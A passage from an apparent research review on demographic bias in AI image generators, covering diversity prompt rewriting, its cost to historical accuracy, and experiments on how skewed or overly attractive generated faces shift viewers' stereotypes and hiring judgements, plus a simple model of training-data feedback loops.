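|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Asks for people from diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| States that anyone can have the role, whatever their skin colour or race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
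| The same, with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The diversity instructions lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but turning them off does not make historical pictures accurate. Without them, the pictures were still wrong for about a third of the groups. DALL·E 3's own rewriter may have contributed to these errors, but Stable Diffusion 2.0, which had no such rewriter, scored about the same (63.7%). FairFace's mistakes probably lowered both scores, because one wrongly labelled face can add a group that isn't in the picture.

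Wan and colleagues' headline figure, a 182% increase in the difference from real levels of diversity, overstates the effect because it averages relative changes for race and gender. The increases were 50% and 63% for race, but over 300% for gender because the starting value was so small. One of DALL·E 3's gender results also matches a Stable Diffusion result in all four measures, which looks like a copying error, so the race figures are more reliable.

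Their remedy adds facts to the prompt about who took part in the event. A language model either generates these facts from its training or summarises them from Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia facts raised accuracy above that of the plain prompt. This result is somewhat circular, because the method searched Wikipedia with the same procedure the researchers had used to establish the correct answers. It still shows that DALL·E 3 could follow historical information in the prompt.

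Asking the language model to "think step by step" was less reliable. Even when its reasoning included the fact that only men had taken part in an event, the diversity instruction could lead it to plan a mixed group. The prompt has to state which request takes priority, because more reasoning alone doesn't resolve the conflict.

*Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) argues that the idea of a factuality tax is too restrictive. In interviews about different image interfaces, some participants found varied pictures more accurate. One said that a picture of a diverse crowd worshipping Jesus simply showed how worshippers are. An added picture of the suffragette movement brought out a part of its history without hiding the racism of the time. Pictures can therefore be both varied and accurate, especially when the usual pictures of an event leave out people who were there. Many participants were still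 concerned about pictures that add people who were not present, and these examples don't justify such additions.

### Excluded people and hidden changes

Corrections have been criticized from two directions, and both criticisms are justified. If a generator almost never draws a woman as an engineer, users who want one have to ask for her, while users who want a man don't. Some models fail to produce one even when asked. Leaving the default alone is also a choice about whom to show, since the developer selected the training data and the guidance scale.

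The other complaint is that a product changes the user's prompt without telling them. If someone asks for a picture of a particular historical group and gets a different group, the picture is factually wrong, and they may not realise it. Even when the prompt doesn't specify who should appear, an artist may have wanted the model's ordinary response, and a researcher who doesn't know about the rewriting could mistake the rewriter's choices for the image model's.

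These complaints conflict less than they seemed to in the public argument over Gemini, because they mostly concern different prompts. A product can vary the people when the prompt doesn't specify them, follow any description the user gives, and look up the participants when the prompt names a real event. The DivBench results suggest that a language model that reads the prompt can usually tell these cases apart.

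Some historical prompts have no clear correct answer. For their study of everyday activities since the seventeenth century, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić could not establish a reliable record of who did what across so many regions and periods. They used a language model's estimates as a rough reference and warned that these carry the model's own biases. A product that draws "a person listening to music in the eighteenth century" still has to depict someone. It could at least show users the rewritten prompt so they can change it if they disagree with the choice.

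## What do skewed images do to the people who see them?

Pictures of professionals can do harm in two ways. The first is harm by depiction, in which the pictures show a group wrongly or leave it out, as when a generator draws almost no female engineers. This harm occurs even if nobody acts on the pictures. The second is harm by consequence, in which the pictures lead people to judge or treat somebody differently, as when an employer who has seen hundreds of pictures of male engineers underrates a woman who applies.

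How images depict people is easier to measure than how they affect viewers, because an audit needs only pictures. Researchers have counted who appears and measured how much the people in a group resemble each other. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* compared 1,000 SDXL faces for each of six racial groups. White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least, and nearly all the Middle Eastern men had beards. The ranking is uncertain because the similarity scores came from the researchers' own race classifier, which may place some groups closer together than others. Photographs also show stereotypes. *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, a Springer Nature press release, describes an analysis of nearly 1.4 million online images in which women looked younger than men across occupations.

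The experiments below test what viewers believe after seeing skewed images and how they rate fictional job applicants, but none of them tracks real hiring decisions.

### What image search does to estimates

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked people in the US what percentage of workers in various jobs are women. Two weeks later, the researchers showed the same people eight image results for each job, with the mix of men and women altered, and asked again.

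The first answers were fairly accurate, and people mostly stuck to them. The images accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. If we treat this as a weight, switching the images from eight men to eight women would raise someone's estimate by about 7 percentage points. Google's real results in 2013 were much less extreme. For a job with equal numbers of men and women, about 45% of the images would show women. At the same weight, that 5-point shortfall would lower an estimate by only about a third of a point. Image generators are closer to the extreme case because they often show a job as nearly all men. But participants answered right after a single viewing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

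*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that compared pictures with text and was preregistered, meaning its plan was published in advance. The 423 people who finished it came from a nationally representative US sample. One group searched Google Images for 22 jobs and uploaded a picture of each. Another searched Google News and uploaded written descriptions, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated each job on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

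On average, the image group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. This difference is small on a scale two units wide, but it was much larger for some jobs. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. The text group did not differ from the control group, probably because a written description can leave out gender, which a portrait usually shows.

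Participants also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group and still scored significantly higher three days later. But it did not differ significantly from the text group, and Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results only suggestive.

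*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022), an earlier study, came closer to showing harmful consequences. It found that biased search results led people to think and act in ways that reinforce inequality. In hiring, people who had seen stereotyped pictures of an occupation favoured men more than did people who had seen less stereotyped ones, according to the summary in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025).

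### Experiments with generated professionals

The audit that compared SDXL's faces also included survey experiments. Participants saw six generated pictures of people in one job, such as accountant or tailor, and noted each person's apparent age, gender and race. They then estimated the percentage of men in that job in the US. People who saw six men gave higher estimates than people who saw no pictures, while those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Telling participants that an artist had made the pictures did not change the results.

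The results for race were weaker. Seeing six White faces did not significantly change estimates of how many US chefs, dietitians or journalists are White. A mixed set lowered the estimates, but a lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. The paper's abstract is therefore too broad in saying that skewed pictures increase both racial and gender biases. Asking about each pictured person's gender and race probably also drew attention to the pattern.

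*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment with 100 people. Participants repeatedly saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, 85% of whom were White men, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. The share of choices that went to the White man rose from 32.4% before the images to 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The researchers replicated the result in a follow-up experiment, but did not test how long the effect lasts.

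Sim and colleagues found no such effect on a broader stereotype. Across three studies, 1,881 people used what they believed was a prototype image generator. The researchers controlled how many men and women it showed for 12 jobs, including physicist and nurse, then tested how strongly participants linked men with brilliance. Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen this link compared with pictures of objects, even when all four people shown for each job had the stereotypical gender.

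Pictures that reversed the stereotypes, showing female physicists and male nurses, seemed to weaken the link in the first study, where the average score was 0.10, compared with 0.20 for people who had seen only objects. But the difference was not significant in the second study and went slightly the other way in the third. Averaged over the three studies, the effect is about 0.11 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. None of the picture sets changed what participants in the first study openly said about men, women and brilliance.

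These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Seeing male accountants can change an answer about accountants without changing what someone thinks about men's intelligence. Sim and colleagues also found that frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views. This is only a correlation, and people with such views may use generators more.

Participants in the third study also said which images they wanted. About 44% preferred images that match the real workforce, 32% preferred equal numbers, and 18% said it didn't matter. Only 4% chose images that reverse the usual imbalance, the kind that had seemed to reduce bias in the first study.

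### Attractive faces and the next applicant

A picture can also misrepresent people by making them too good-looking. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 51,300 faces from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. The prompts, which never mentioned attractiveness, combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels, "male" or "female", and eight jobs, though some left out one of the three.

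The researchers also had 550 US adults rate the attractiveness of a sample of 1,374 generated and photographed faces. The photographs averaged 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. Faces from all 23 generators with enough rated faces averaged higher, by between 0.34 points for Stable Diffusion 3 and 2.06 for GPT Image 1.5. Three programs that estimate attractiveness also rated generated faces higher on average, but they rated faces from some recent commercial generators the same as the photographs or lower. Alvero and colleagues rely on the human ratings for this comparison because the programs agreed only moderately with people.

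The programs were more useful for comparing groups across all the faces. Averaged over the 27 generators, faces from prompts with "White" scored highest. The programs' rankings differed at the top, where one put Korean faces first, but all three put Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three, with Nigerian faces last.

The programs could favour White faces, so the researchers also ran them on photographs. On the first program's scale, White faces scored 0.23 points above Black faces in photographs and 0.61 points above them in generated images. The other two programs also showed a larger gap for generated faces. So a constant preference for White faces can't explain the whole result, though the programs might still respond differently to the same styling or lighting on different faces. This is evidence of harm by depiction, since the generators raised some groups' scores more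 than others'.

Alvero and colleagues ran a preregistered hiring simulation with 570 US adults. Each participant first rated four applicants for a customer service job, which showed how strict that participant was. Participants then saw 20 more profiles. For eight of these, one group saw ordinary photographs, another saw retouched versions of the same photographs, and a third saw generated faces. The other 12 profiles had photographs of real people and were the same for every group. The table shows how participants rated those 12.

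| Rating of the same 12 applicants | Group that saw ordinary photographs | Group that saw retouched photographs | Group that saw generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability (1 to 7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| Share advanced to an interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |

After adjustment for strictness, generated faces lowered the real applicants' hireability by 0.15 points and their trustworthiness by 0.17. Interview invitations fell by about 0.6 among the 12 applicants. All three differences were statistically significant, but two only narrowly.

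This experiment tests exposure to very attractive generated faces. It does not test gender skew, because every group saw four men and four women among the eight varied profiles. Alvero and colleagues chose faces with an average rating of 5.75, higher than the average for any generator they tested, so a typical set of generated faces would probably have a smaller effect. The photographs in the comparison averaged only 2.99. No group saw real people as attractive as the generated ones, so good looks alone might explain the result. The two sets also differed in ethnic mix.

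If every real applicant is rated lower, the same person may still rank first and get the job. The lower ratings matter more if an employer requires a minimum score, or if only some applicants use generated portraits. In the simulation, profiles with generated faces received slightly higher ratings for hireability and trustworthiness than profiles with ordinary photographs, but were not significantly more likely to reach an interview.

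### Do skewed images make the next model worse?

The feedback loop that Naik and Nushi warned of, in which stereotyped images enter later training data, does not always increase the skew. The result depends on how the published images differ from the training data. Suppose that photographs of a job always show $m_0$ percent men, and that a fraction $q$ of each new training set consists of pictures from the previous model. If the published pictures show $a$ percentage points more men than that model's training data, the share of men in the next training set is

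$$m_{\text{next}}=(1-q)\,m_0+q\,(m+a)$$

where $m$ is the share in the previous training set. Repeated retraining brings the share towards

$$m=m_0+\frac{q}{1-q}\,a$$

If 70% of the people in the photographs are men and $a=5$, the share of men settles at about 71% when a fifth of the pictures are generated, 75% when half are, and 90% when four-fifths are. If $a$ is zero, the share stays at 70% however many generated pictures the data contain. The loop therefore raises the share only if there is some amplification at each round, and researchers still disagree about how much the models themselves contribute. A product that overcorrects, as DALL·E 3 appeared to do when it drew mostly female CEOs, would instead push the share of men down.

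People can add to the skew by choosing which pictures to publish. When Kay and colleagues asked participants to pick one search result for a business presentation, they tended to choose someone of the majority gender for the job. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments, with 2,994 US adults, on how people choose among generated pictures. The more stereotyped pictures a set contained, the more likely people were to select one. Making people aware of the stereotypes helped only when they considered the stereotypes harmful. If a generator draws 70% men and users are one and a half times as likely to publish a picture of a man, men will make up 78% of the published pictures, which will then be more skewed than the training data even if the model copied that data perfectly.

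Glickman and Sharot demonstrated a different feedback loop. In one experiment, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although the correct figure was 50%. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled groups "more sad" 65% of the time. When new participants saw this classifier's answers, their "more sad" judgements rose from 50% to 56% on average, and to 61% by the last block of trials.

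That loop runs from people through a classifier to other people. A classifier always picks the more likely answer, so it can turn a slight bias into a large one. When the researchers trained their classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" for every group of faces. A diffusion model that had learned a 53:47 mixture would instead produce both kinds of picture in about those proportions, unless strong guidance exaggerated the difference.

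None of these experiments trained an image generator on another generator's pictures and then counted the people in its output. On their evidence, the idea that generated images make later models more skewed is a conjecture with a plausible mechanism. The size of $q$ is also uncertain. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online, but a picture enters a training set only if a crawler finds it with a caption and the developer's filters keep it. Researchers could test the conjecture by training one model on photographs alone and others on known mixtures of photographs and generated pictures, with the same settings.

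### Outdated and false pictures

There is less evidence on what people learn from pictures of an outdated president or a wrong Doric capital. The closest results come from the survey experiments with SDXL's faces, in which misleading pictures changed people's answers to factual questions. Participants who saw six bearded Middle Eastern men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards than people who saw no pictures. Pictures of six Middle Eastern women with covered heads had a similar effect on estimates of how many Middle Eastern women wear head coverings.

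These questions were about a proportion, which few people know exactly. An outdated picture of a famous office-holder will probably mislead fewer viewers, because many already know who holds the office. The risk is greater for a product's new packaging, a foreign minister or a Neanderthal's posture, because viewers may have nothing to compare the picture with. An outdated picture can also do harm through what it depicts, even if it misleads no one. For example, if pictures of an office-holder keep showing a newly elected leader's predecessor, the new leader is left out even if every viewer notices the mistake.

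Researchers could measure the consequences by giving one group a short article with an outdated or incorrect generated picture and another group the same article with a correct one, then testing both groups a week later. The delay would help separate what people learned from what they had only just seen. The experiment should include familiar and obscure topics, because averaging the results across both could hide a large effect on the obscure ones.
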